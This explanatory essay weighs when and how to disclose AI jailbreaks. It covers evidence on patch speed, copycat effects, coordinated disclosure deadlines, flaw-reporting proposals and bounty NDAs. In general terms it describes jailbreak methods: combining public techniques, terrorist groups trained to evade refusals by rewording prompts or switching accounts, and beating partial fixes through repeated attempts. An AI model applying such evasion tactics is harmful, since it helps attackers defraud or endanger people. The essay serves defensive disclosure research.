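- *Options in between.* A finder can publish a warning without the prompt, or agree to an embargo and publish after the fix.

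### Evidence on repair speed

The example assumes that publication makes developers hurry. The best-known evidence for this comes from software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2006) compared how quickly vendors patched flaws that were public and flaws that were not, using combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports to vendors.

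An earlier version of *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) reported that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors were faster than others. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had good contacts with them and its analysis was useful. A trusted intermediary may therefore also speed up repairs, without telling any attackers.

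If the 137% figure means that a patch becomes 2.37 times as likely on any given day, and that daily chance stays constant, the average wait for a patch falls to about 42% of what it was. Publication would then be better only when more than 42% of attackers already had the flaw. This is close to the 40% threshold in the example, though a constant daily chance is a strong assumption.

The study was observational, so the published and secret flaws may have differed in ways that also affected repair. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post, reanalyses the team's data for 2001 to 2003 and reports that, in the raw data, public flaws took *longer* to fix than private ones. The post suggests that this was because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors gave those priority.

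After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the post concludes that flaws kept private took about 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model. It puts the difference at around 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones. Its author calls the averaging "hand waving" and says the model fits very poorly.

The post may also have a more serious problem. Its printed average effect for private disclosure is positive, which in this kind of statistical model normally means that privately disclosed flaws were patched *faster* on average. It is therefore safer not to count the post as confirmation of the original study.

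The quality of a repair also matters, not just its speed. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a theoretical paper, models an authority that decides how long a vendor gets before publication, and notes that this period affects both how good the patch is and how quickly it arrives. A rushed safeguard on an AI model might miss small variations of the jailbreak or block many harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately let Fable 5's classifiers block some benign requests to reduce the number of dangerous ones that get through.

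The evidence gives some support to the idea that publication makes software vendors act faster, but the data are more than twenty years old and don't cover AI models. Changing a classifier may take less time than writing a software patch, while retraining a model may take much more.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far the example has had one finder, but several people may discover the same jailbreak independently, and any one of them can make it permanently public. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why this leads to too much publication, even if everyone means well.

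Suppose that publishing a jailbreak would be harmful, and that ten researchers have found it. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty researchers, it would be about 88%. The researcher most optimistic about publication ends up making the decision, and that person is more likely than the others to be mistaken.

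This calculation assumes that the researchers' mistakes are independent, which they rarely are. Researchers often share training, read the same guidance and talk to each other. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be 10%, the same as for a single researcher. The real figure is probably between 10% and 65%. Discussion can lower it by correcting a mistake, but it can also spread one, for instance if a respected member of the group is wrong.

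Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give more weight to what the rest of the group would decide, and less to their own judgement. A researcher who thinks publication is safe should ask why nobody else has published. Perhaps nobody else has found the jailbreak, or perhaps several people have found it and decided not to publish. A shared rule, or a coordinator who hears from every finder, makes it easier to tell which.

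However, if ten researchers found the jailbreak independently, it can't be very hard to find, and a fair number of attackers probably have it too. In the worked example this means a higher *k*, which strengthens the case for publishing if publication would speed up the fix. A researcher who learns that nine others have found the same jailbreak therefore has reason to distrust her own judgement that publication is safe, but also to think that secrecy protects fewer people than she had supposed.

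## Whether published accounts produce imitators

The case for withholding a jailbreak depends partly on how many readers would copy it. People who worry about this often talk about copycats, a word that covers at least three different effects. The examples below are invented.

| Effect | Example | What would change in crime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a method | A fraudster whose requests the chatbot always refused reads how to get past the refusals | More crimes by this method, and probably more crimes overall |
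| Being moved to act | A reader who had never considered fraud decides to try it | More crimes overall, perhaps by several methods |
| Choosing one method over another | A fraudster who used to write his own letters switches to the chatbot | More crimes by this method and fewer by others |

*Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) similarly distinguishes contagion, which incites people to act, from imitation, in which they learn from earlier offenders.

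A published account may produce imitators by teaching readers a method or by inspiring them to attempt something similar. The difference matters because cutting the prompt from a report makes the method harder to learn but does much less to deter a reader inspired by the story.

### Media reports of suicide

Researchers have published more than 150 studies on whether media reports of suicide lead to further suicides. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled studies that compared deaths before and after coverage of real suicides, over periods of up to two months. They found 31 suitable studies and based their main results on the 20 that had a moderate risk of bias.

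| Deaths counted | Studies | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides, after coverage of a celebrity's suicide | 14 | +13% | +8% to +18% |
| Suicides by the celebrity's method, after coverage that reported it | 11 | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| All suicides, for each extra article about suicide in general | 5 | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% |

If coverage only changed which method people chose, the total number of suicides would stay the same. The 13% rise therefore suggests that coverage led some people to act. The larger rise for the celebrity's own method suggests that information about methods also matters, but it's hard to say how much.

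Suppose that a country normally has 100 suicides in a month, and that the total rises by 13 while deaths by the reported method rise by 30%. If that method normally accounts for 20 of the 100 deaths, it accounts for only 6 of the additional ones, and the other 7 involved methods that the coverage did not describe. If it normally accounts for 60, the rise means 18 more deaths, so deaths by other methods must have fallen by 5 and some people must have switched methods. Deaths by other methods rise whenever the reported method normally accounts for less than 43% of suicides (13 ÷ 30). Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues point out that a single method usually accounts for a limited share, which makes the first case more likely. This is a rough check, because the 13% and 30% figures come from sets of studies that only partly overlap.

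The 30% figure compares deaths before and after the coverage. Editors can't use it to estimate how many deaths they would prevent by leaving out the method, because that would require comparing coverage that reported the method with coverage that didn't.

A more important limit for AI is that the team left out 19 studies of newly emerging methods, partly because so few people had used those methods before the coverage began. A new jailbreak is closer to these cases. The remaining studies mostly concern established methods, so they reveal more about motivation and choice than about learning something new.

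Before-and-after studies also can't prove that coverage caused the deaths. The estimates for celebrities varied a good deal, and three of the 14 studies were about the same actor. Dropping two of those three reduces the estimated rise from 13% to 10%. Researchers may also have left studies that found no effect unpublished, which would make the estimate too high. But some of the "celebrities" were little-known regional politicians, so the effect of a famous person's death may be larger.

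The near-zero result for general coverage doesn't show that ordinary reports are harmless. It comes from five studies, mostly from one region, with a typical follow-up of one day. Those studies also grouped all kinds of articles together, including stories that may have helped people.

### Evidence that coverage can protect people

Accounts of people who got through a suicidal crisis can reduce suicidal thinking and may prevent deaths. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is preparing to kill himself when others talk him out of it. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) mentions a song by the rapper Logic that substantially increased calls to an American crisis line. *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012) reviewed 56 articles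 and found that researchers had studied protective effects less than harmful ones.

Many countries have guidelines on reporting suicide that ask journalists to leave out the method, avoid sensational language and tell readers where to find help. Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries to find out whether these guidelines work. After a country introduced them, articles were 33% more likely to leave out the method.

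Whether this saved lives is much less clear. Only three studies counted deaths, and together they suggest a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Austria had the largest fall, mainly in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* describes a less encouraging case, in which suicides rose by about 10% in the US, Canada and Australia after a well-known actor died in 2014, even though efforts to work with journalists on better coverage had gone well in Canada and Australia.

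The practical lesson for AI incident reporting is that writers will often leave out a method if asked. The evidence on motivation applies poorly to AI misuse. Suicide coverage affects people in distress, many of whom are undecided and can be swayed by a hopeful story. A fraudster feels no such distress about whether to commit fraud, and an article is unlikely to dissuade him. A protective passage in a misuse report would have to be for potential victims, for instance by explaining how to recognise the scam.

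### Mass killings

In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) tested whether one attack makes another more likely. They used newspaper and campaign-group records of attacks in the US because no complete official record existed. In their model, attacks happen at some background rate, and each attack raises the chance of another. This extra risk is highest at first and then fades.

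| Type of attack | Number | Further attacks prompted by each one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms (four or more dead) | 176 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Mass shootings with three or fewer dead | 373 | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.62 |

If the first estimate is right, earlier attacks prompted about three in ten of the mass killings with firearms. After an attack, the risk stayed raised for 13 days on average.

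Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion for the smaller shootings, and suggest that these are too common to cause much of a sensation. But the estimate for these shootings, 0.28, is almost the same as the one for mass killings, only less certain, so the data can't show that smaller shootings are less contagious.

A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't measure media coverage. Copied attacks did not tend to happen near the originals, which would make sense if people heard about the originals on national news. But the researchers acknowledge that they tested for contagion "by whatever means", and that biases in the records could have produced the pattern.

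Later researchers disagree about whether the pattern exists. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on media exposure and a rare form of family killing, summarises several of their studies. It reports that Lankford and Tomek used a different definition and model and found no more clustering than chance would produce. Fox and colleagues examined coverage itself and found that shootings lead to more coverage, but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* does report a significant effect of online coverage, but it measured coverage by counting online reports, considered only the most recent previous shooting, and could not account for the growth of social media.

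These results can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Dubow and colleagues, whom the same summary cites, call the evidence on overall rates mixed but note that well-publicised shootings clearly serve as models for some individuals. A man who was going to attack anyway may learn or choose a method by studying an earlier attack. This could make his attack worse, but studies that count attacks would miss the effect because the number of attacks would not change.

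The shooting research is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks in either direction. It is mostly about whether publicity moves people to act, whereas the main worry about a published jailbreak is that people who already want to do harm will learn how.

### Crimes where the method is the hard part

Research on ordinary crime deals more directly with methods. *When severe violence becomes a script* also describes Surette's finding that a minority of prisoners said they had tried a crime they had seen depicted. They usually copied the technique. He concludes that copying is more common in property crime and other crimes with a practical aim, because the media can supply usable instructions, and rarer in violence that expresses anger or grievance, because few people have the motivation.

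This evidence is limited because prisoners may misremember where an idea came from or find it convenient to blame a film, and Helfgott found that anecdotes dominate the research on copycat crime. But if Surette is right, people should copy methods of fraud and computer intrusion more often than methods of mass killing, because many people already want the money.

Attacks on software fit his description. Anthropic says attackers sometimes work out an exploit from a public report or a patch. These attackers already want to break into computers, and they use the report or patch to find out where to look. A jailbreak for writing fraudulent letters probably fits too, but one that yields advice on biological weapons fits less well, because few readers could act on the advice.

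### How jailbreaks circulate

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on the social network X. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers, and both want developers to accept more outside reports, so they are arguing for a position. But they also describe a useful test from research by one of them, which combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

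This shows that public techniques still work when experts combine them, but not how many criminals have learned them or whether someone with less practice would get the same results.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Google is less optimistic, and has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Even if fixes are usually quick, old techniques are still useful, perhaps because a developer can block a particular prompt without blocking the technique behind it, which somebody then combines with another technique to make a new prompt.

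A published prompt and a published explanation of why it worked may be dangerous over different periods. The prompt is most dangerous in the first days, when it still works and anybody can paste it. Once the model is fixed, the prompt may be nearly useless, at least on that model. The explanation is harder to use but could stay useful for much longer. An author who waits for the fix before publishing a full analysis has dealt with the danger from the prompt, but perhaps not the danger from the explanation.

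### Jailbreaking lessons for Boko Haram

In 2026, several news outlets reported that foreign jihadists had taught members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, to get past chatbots' safeguards. The reports were based on a study by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who has worked on the group for almost a decade. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria.

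According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. One included 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and explained how to write prompts and jailbreak chatbots. Both main factions then set up AI units, which ASIS International says had between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves and had to pass their questions to a commander or the unit.

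The lessons seem to have covered more than a list of prompts. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users could try another approach, ask the outside trainers for help, or switch accounts. A developer that blocked one of their jailbreaks would have inconvenienced the group, but some members would still have known how to look for another.

The evidence on how much this helped the group is limited. Juelich relied on the memories of former members, and she neither measured how far AI improved the group's abilities nor claimed that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. She also didn't test whether the same methods work against current safeguards. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, called AI a "force multiplier" and said it is less likely to produce new types of attack than to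 make such groups better at what they already do.

The number of news stories shouldn't add much confidence, because they draw on the same interviews. They also disagree about when the interviews took place. Modern Ghana dates the most recent to mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026.

Even if every account is accurate, these lessons are weak evidence that published reports create imitators. The commanders learned from instructors who came to their camps, and they were fighting a war long before anyone showed them a chatbot. Redacting a public report would not have stopped the lessons. The instructors must have learned jailbreaking somewhere, possibly from public posts, but showing that would require separate evidence.

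One episode comes closer to imitation. A former commander told Juelich that government troops had dug a trench around a base and that his men had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film. The Indian Express article *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* recounts that the men asked a chatbot how to do the same. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

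The fighters got the idea from the film and the instructions from the chatbot. This is one man's account, and how to do a motorcycle stunt is not a secret. But it suggests a weakness in the usual advice to describe an attack without explaining how to carry it out. If readers can ask a chatbot for the details the author left out, leaving them out protects people only as well as the chatbot's safeguards do.

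The same difficulty applies to coverage of the study. The reports I have described name the chatbots the group used, which in Bostrom's terms is an attention hazard, and explain how it organised its units, which is a template hazard. But other armed groups may not have needed the press. Juelich argues that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, though she infers this from how the organisation shares technical knowledge.

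### How speed and cost affect copying

In one model of mass killings, an attack raised the risk of another for an average of 13 days. Developers may fix a jailbreak sooner than that, which could prevent much of the copying unless most imitators act before the fix.

Suppose a developer blocks a jailbreak 3 days after it is published. If the delay before each reader copies it follows the same exponential distribution as in the model, with an average of *m* days, the share who copy it before the fix is 1 − e^(−3/*m*).

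| Average delay before copying | Share who copy it before the fix |
|---|---|
| 13 days | 21% |
| 3 days | 63% |
| 1 day | 95% |

People planning a mass killing may need time to prepare, but someone with a chatbot already open can try a published prompt in about a minute. The bottom row is therefore probably more accurate for a prompt that works as written, and a fix within days would mainly stop late imitators. If the report describes the technique without the prompt, readers need longer to work it out, so the same fix prevents more of the copying.

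Because jailbreaks are easy to copy, the number of copies is a misleading measure of harm. Many people will try a jailbreak just to see what happens and do nothing further with it. A prompt copied a thousand times might lead to no crimes, or to one very serious crime.

None of the studies described above follows a published report of AI misuse through to a later copy of it. A developer that runs its own model could attempt this with its logs, by counting uses of a technique before and after a report appears. It could then look at who the new users are:

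- People whose harmful requests had previously failed would suggest that readers learned a method.
- People who had been using other jailbreaks would suggest that they switched.
- People who had never made a harmful request would be the best candidates for having been moved to act, though some would only be curious.

The count of recorded uses could rise even if actual uses did not, because developers often get better at recognising a technique once they have read about it. Comparing the same detector's results on old and new logs would help, if the developer had kept the old ones. Anyone counting would still have to separate criminals from the researchers and journalists who try a jailbreak when it becomes news.

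## Coordinated disclosure applied to jailbreaks

Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to publish it can compromise by telling the developer first and everyone else after the fix. Computer security researchers have handled software flaws this way for about thirty years. The practice, which they call coordinated vulnerability disclosure, has conventions for who hears of a flaw, in what order, and how long the finder waits before publishing.

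### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a piece of software that several companies build into their products. The usual procedure, which roughly follows the phases in HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, goes like this:

1. She sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If she can't reach the vendor, or many vendors have the same flaw, she can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.
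2. The vendor or coordinator carries out triage, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is.
3. The coordinator tells the other affected vendors.
4. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it from the public for an agreed period, called an embargo.
5. The vendors write and test a fix.
6. The researcher, a vendor or the coordinator publishes an advisory about the flaw, and users install the fix.

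CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says that CERT/CC can turn down a valid report at the triage stage, for instance because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. If CERT/CC accepts the report, its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. They often include outside experts, CERT/CC's sponsors, vendors whose products don't have the flaw, and critical infrastructure sites it thinks are at risk. A vendor that disputes the finding can have its own statement published alongside CERT/CC's.

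### Deadlines

Without a deadline, a vendor could extend an embargo forever by never fixing the flaw. CERT/CC therefore publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard, and it will negotiate dates with vendors.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, recently tightened its disclosure policy. Under the new policy, the team publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. Previously, a vendor that met the 90-day deadline got another 30 days for users to install the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* dates the new policy to 13 November 2026. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according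 to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

Project Zero's reasons are that language models make attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo and help them work out an exploit from a patch almost immediately. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own change, reported in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it will publish the critical and high-severity ones after 30 days and the rest after 45, instead of waiting 90 days for all of them. The new limits start on 1 January 2027, according to Punto Informatico's *Dettagli sulle vulnerabilità dopo 30 giorni per colpa dell'AI*.

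Project Zero doesn't vary its deadline by severity, because a flaw's severity affects how much harm attackers can do with it but not how likely they are to find it. The earlier worked example partly supports this. If every attacker-day does twice as much harm, both options become twice as bad, so the better option stays the same. But the example counted only exposure to attack. Publication also has benefits that don't grow with severity, such as teaching other researchers, and the harm from a very dangerous flaw can outweigh them.

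Project Zero adopted deadlines because, when its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, many fixes took over six months and some never arrived (Google Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws it had reported.

A 30-day limit will be much harder to meet. At the start of November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from that year. Vendors had dealt with 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. These figures overstate how quickly vendors dealt with reports, because they leave out those that were still open. Six other reports had passed the deadline without a fix, and five concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

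Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and pressure vendors to deal with Project Zero's reports before more severe ones. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told the press that maintainers might burn out and give up.

Project Zero's older answer to such worries was that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help. A typical flaw is only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have managed without the report. This argument is weaker now that AI can do some of the building, and it applies poorly to jailbreaks because a prompt that works as written needs no further development. Publishing a jailbreak after the developer missed the deadline to fix it would therefore do far more harm.

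### A fix that works most of the time

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that fixing a machine learning model may involve retraining it, changing its design or even redefining its purpose. They add that a model has no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. The same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

The table uses invented success rates to show why this matters. It assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went.

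| Safeguard | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix (60% success per attempt) | 60% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| After a partial fix (5%) | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| After a better fix (1%) | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The partial fix stops more than 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded, but an attacker who tries 20 times is about as likely to succeed as he used to be with one attempt. Whether the fix is good enough depends on what else the developer does. If the developer monitors for suspicious requests and closes his account after the third, he may not get to make 20 attempts.

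It is also hard to confirm that a fix has worked. If the developer tries the jailbreak 50 times and the model refuses every time, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 refusals in a row. Even then, the result covers only the prompts tested, and an attacker can change the wording.

The parties to an embargo need to agree in advance what counts as fixed, for example a success rate below 1% on the original prompt and a set of variations. Project Zero now publishes on a fixed date, partly because negotiating over whether each flaw had been fixed was becoming unmanageable. A fixed date is less attractive for jailbreaks because the prompt may still work when it is published.

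### One technique, many developers

When the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, CERT/CC's approach would be to tell them all. Project Zero normally shares its reports only with the vendor responsible for the fix. It has seen wider sharing under embargo lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets included.

Telling more companies about a jailbreak raises the risk of a leak. If ten companies receive it and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. The embargo also has to last until the slowest company has a fix, or publication will expose that company's model to a working attack. But if the jailbreak works on all ten companies' models, telling only one company leaves the other nine unaware of the weakness, so accepting an 18% chance of a leak may well be the better option.

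Other companies build products on a developer's model without controlling it. Software has an equivalent problem, because the maker of a component may fix a flaw long before phone manufacturers pass the fix on to their customers. Project Zero partly addresses this by publishing a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the scheme for Project Zero, called such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It gives the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline.

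A notice about a jailbreak could be equally brief: "A researcher reported a universal jailbreak in this model on 3 March and will publish an account on 2 May." The notice would be a small attention hazard, since it names a model that is currently vulnerable. But people find jailbreaks so often that attackers would learn little from it, and companies using the model would know to ask about a fix.

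### Copies that nobody can update

Disclosure deadlines put pressure on whoever can fix the flaw, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the jailbreak prompt after 45 or 90 days would punish the developer for failing to do something impossible and would put other people at risk of fraud or worse.

Hardware is a fairly close comparison, because nobody can replace every processor in the world within 90 days. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, and says it may still give extra time for hardware. But extra time helps only if somebody can use it. For an open-weight model, the finder could privately tell the companies that host it, so they can add filters, and then publish a warning without the prompt. But some people run the model on their own machines, where no host can add a filter,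 and the prompt may remain dangerous on those copies for as long as anybody uses them.

### Whether a jailbreak is a flaw at all

Developers sometimes dispute that disclosure programmes should cover jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the reasons AI vendors give in their policies. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that "fully mitigating" it may be infeasible. OpenAI wrote that model security problems are a poor fit for bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because the problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

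Google's point about sessions makes sense in ordinary computer security, where the worry is that an attacker will break into somebody else's account. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot doesn't break into anyone else's account, but if they use its answers to defraud a pensioner, the harm falls outside the session. OpenAI's point is stronger, though a flaw that nobody can fix directly may still be worth reporting if the developer can monitor for it.

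When a vendor denies that a flaw needs fixing, Project Zero publishes the details, on the grounds that a harmless bug needs no secrecy. This encourages vendors to take reports seriously. Applying the same rule to a jailbreak would release a working attack because of a disagreement over what counts as a flaw, and would harm other people as well as the developer.

### Two proposals for AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Developers would state the intent and scope in a model card, a public document describing a model, which would be extended to cover the whole system. The intent is what the system is for, with measurable claims where possible. The scope lists known problems that outsiders needn't report, because the developer can't or won't fix them within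 a year.

The same output could then be a flaw in one product and not in another. Suppose a company sells a chatbot with a filter and states on its card that the chatbot doesn't produce hate speech. A prompt that gets hate speech out of it reveals a flaw. If the company also releases the underlying model without the filter, and warns on that model's card that it may produce hate speech, the same prompt doesn't reveal a flaw in the model, because the company has already disclosed the risk.

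A reporter submits the inputs, the outputs and an argument that they violate the card. The developer checks whether the evidence supports the report, then whether the behaviour is in scope and contrary to the intent. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine the developer's confidential data to check, for example, whether the reporter picked a few errors from thousands of correct answers. A single email missed by a spam filter isn't worth a report, but some failures are unacceptable even once, presumably including a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon.

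The proposed system would also automatically rerun each reported example to confirm the flaw, and keep rerunning it after the fix in case the problem returns in a later model. This would be very useful for jailbreaks, since old techniques do return. It would also mean storing a growing collection of prompts that may start working again, so somebody would have to guard it.

A larger weakness is that the panel judges the developer by a standard the developer wrote. A developer that promises little has few reportable flaws, however dangerous its model. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that model cards have no standard, and describe the card for one of Mistral's models as too sparse for the process. Longpre and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting violations of an implicit policy as flaws, although this gives the parties more to dispute.

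The other proposal, from 2025, has 34 authors. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its main parts:

- Researchers would use a standard flaw report, covering the system, how to reproduce the flaw, the policies it violates and, for bad outputs, how often they occur.
- Developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules of engagement. At present, terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can deter honest testing.
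- A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, such as model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear after a delay, which the Center would set and could extend.

The safe harbour addresses a problem that software researchers also face, but it matters a good deal for jailbreaks because a researcher can hardly test a safeguard without asking for something the developer forbids. The frequency figures would also help with partial fixes, since the developer and the reporter could compare the success rate before and after each fix. The Center's role is close to that of CERT/CC, with a longer list of recipients.

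### What a finder meets in practice

Most AI companies have adopted neither proposal. Piao and colleagues took 264 vendors from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and searched the vendors' websites, bounty platforms and search engines for disclosure policies. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

| Approach to AI flaws | Vendors | What this means for a finder |
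|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | The policy explains which AI reports the vendor accepts, or directs them to another channel |
| Silent | 115 | The vendor takes reports of security flaws, but its policy doesn't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 vendors have no channel, and 7 refuse AI reports |

Of the eleven vendor policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Ten policies mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and nine of those accepted reports. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors are more willing to accept reports of model extraction because it puts their own intellectual property at risk.

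These figures need some caution because the policies date from 2025 or earlier, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed types of AI flaws that its policy didn't mention. The study also had no access to private bounty programmes. The companies with the most widely used models do better than the average, since only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel.

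A finder who locates the right channel may have to repeat the work for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The twelve reporting systems they surveyed had forms with 7 to 53 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not for details that developers need to reproduce a flaw, such as the version and whether the person used the model through a website or another company's product.

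FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws in AI, draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more information. The form therefore has six required fields and shows others only where they are relevant. Reporters can download the finished report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to a selection of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases.

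This would help anyone who has found the same jailbreak in five models. But FLARE-AI also makes it easy to send a working jailbreak to too many people, because when a report names a model, the system adds the relevant developers, coordinators and incident databases to the suggested recipients. The reporter controls the final selection, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could abuse the system if it lacked proper access controls. A sensible default for jailbreaks might be to send the prompt only to developers and give databases a version without it. The researchers have tested early versions with people who report flaws, but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

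### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised the conditions of these programmes. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their work to a company that grades it by unpublished criteria. According to the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, Anthropic's participants may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

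Unlike the embargoes in ordinary coordinated disclosure, these agreements have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether the agreements allow a researcher to warn a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. If they don't, researchers who win prize money for the most dangerous kind of jailbreak are barred from telling most of the people who need to fix it.

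Researchers who refuse to sign have few alternatives. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons, which offered no way to describe a method and no promise of a response.

There is a good case for some secrecy in these programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm. Even after a fix, an explanation of why a biological jailbreak worked might help someone build another, and the model's answers might be dangerous on their own. Neither concern justifies hiding that somebody found a jailbreak or how long the developer took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential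 but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

Anthropic already runs a programme much like this for jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks. After the US government reportedly caused access to Claude Fable 5 to be suspended over its cyber capabilities, the company invited anyone to report such jailbreaks of the model. Reporters are unpaid and sign no agreement. They may tell other developers, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

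Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Another possible reason is that defenders can use details of a cyberattack to fix software, whereas the public has few quick defences against a biological weapon. That could justify keeping more of a biological report secret, but it doesn't justify stopping a researcher from warning a rival developer.

Legal risk may also make developers reluctant to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its model's dangers could help someone sue the developer for negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report has fewer such records. If this risk does deter developers, a better reporting form won't help much.

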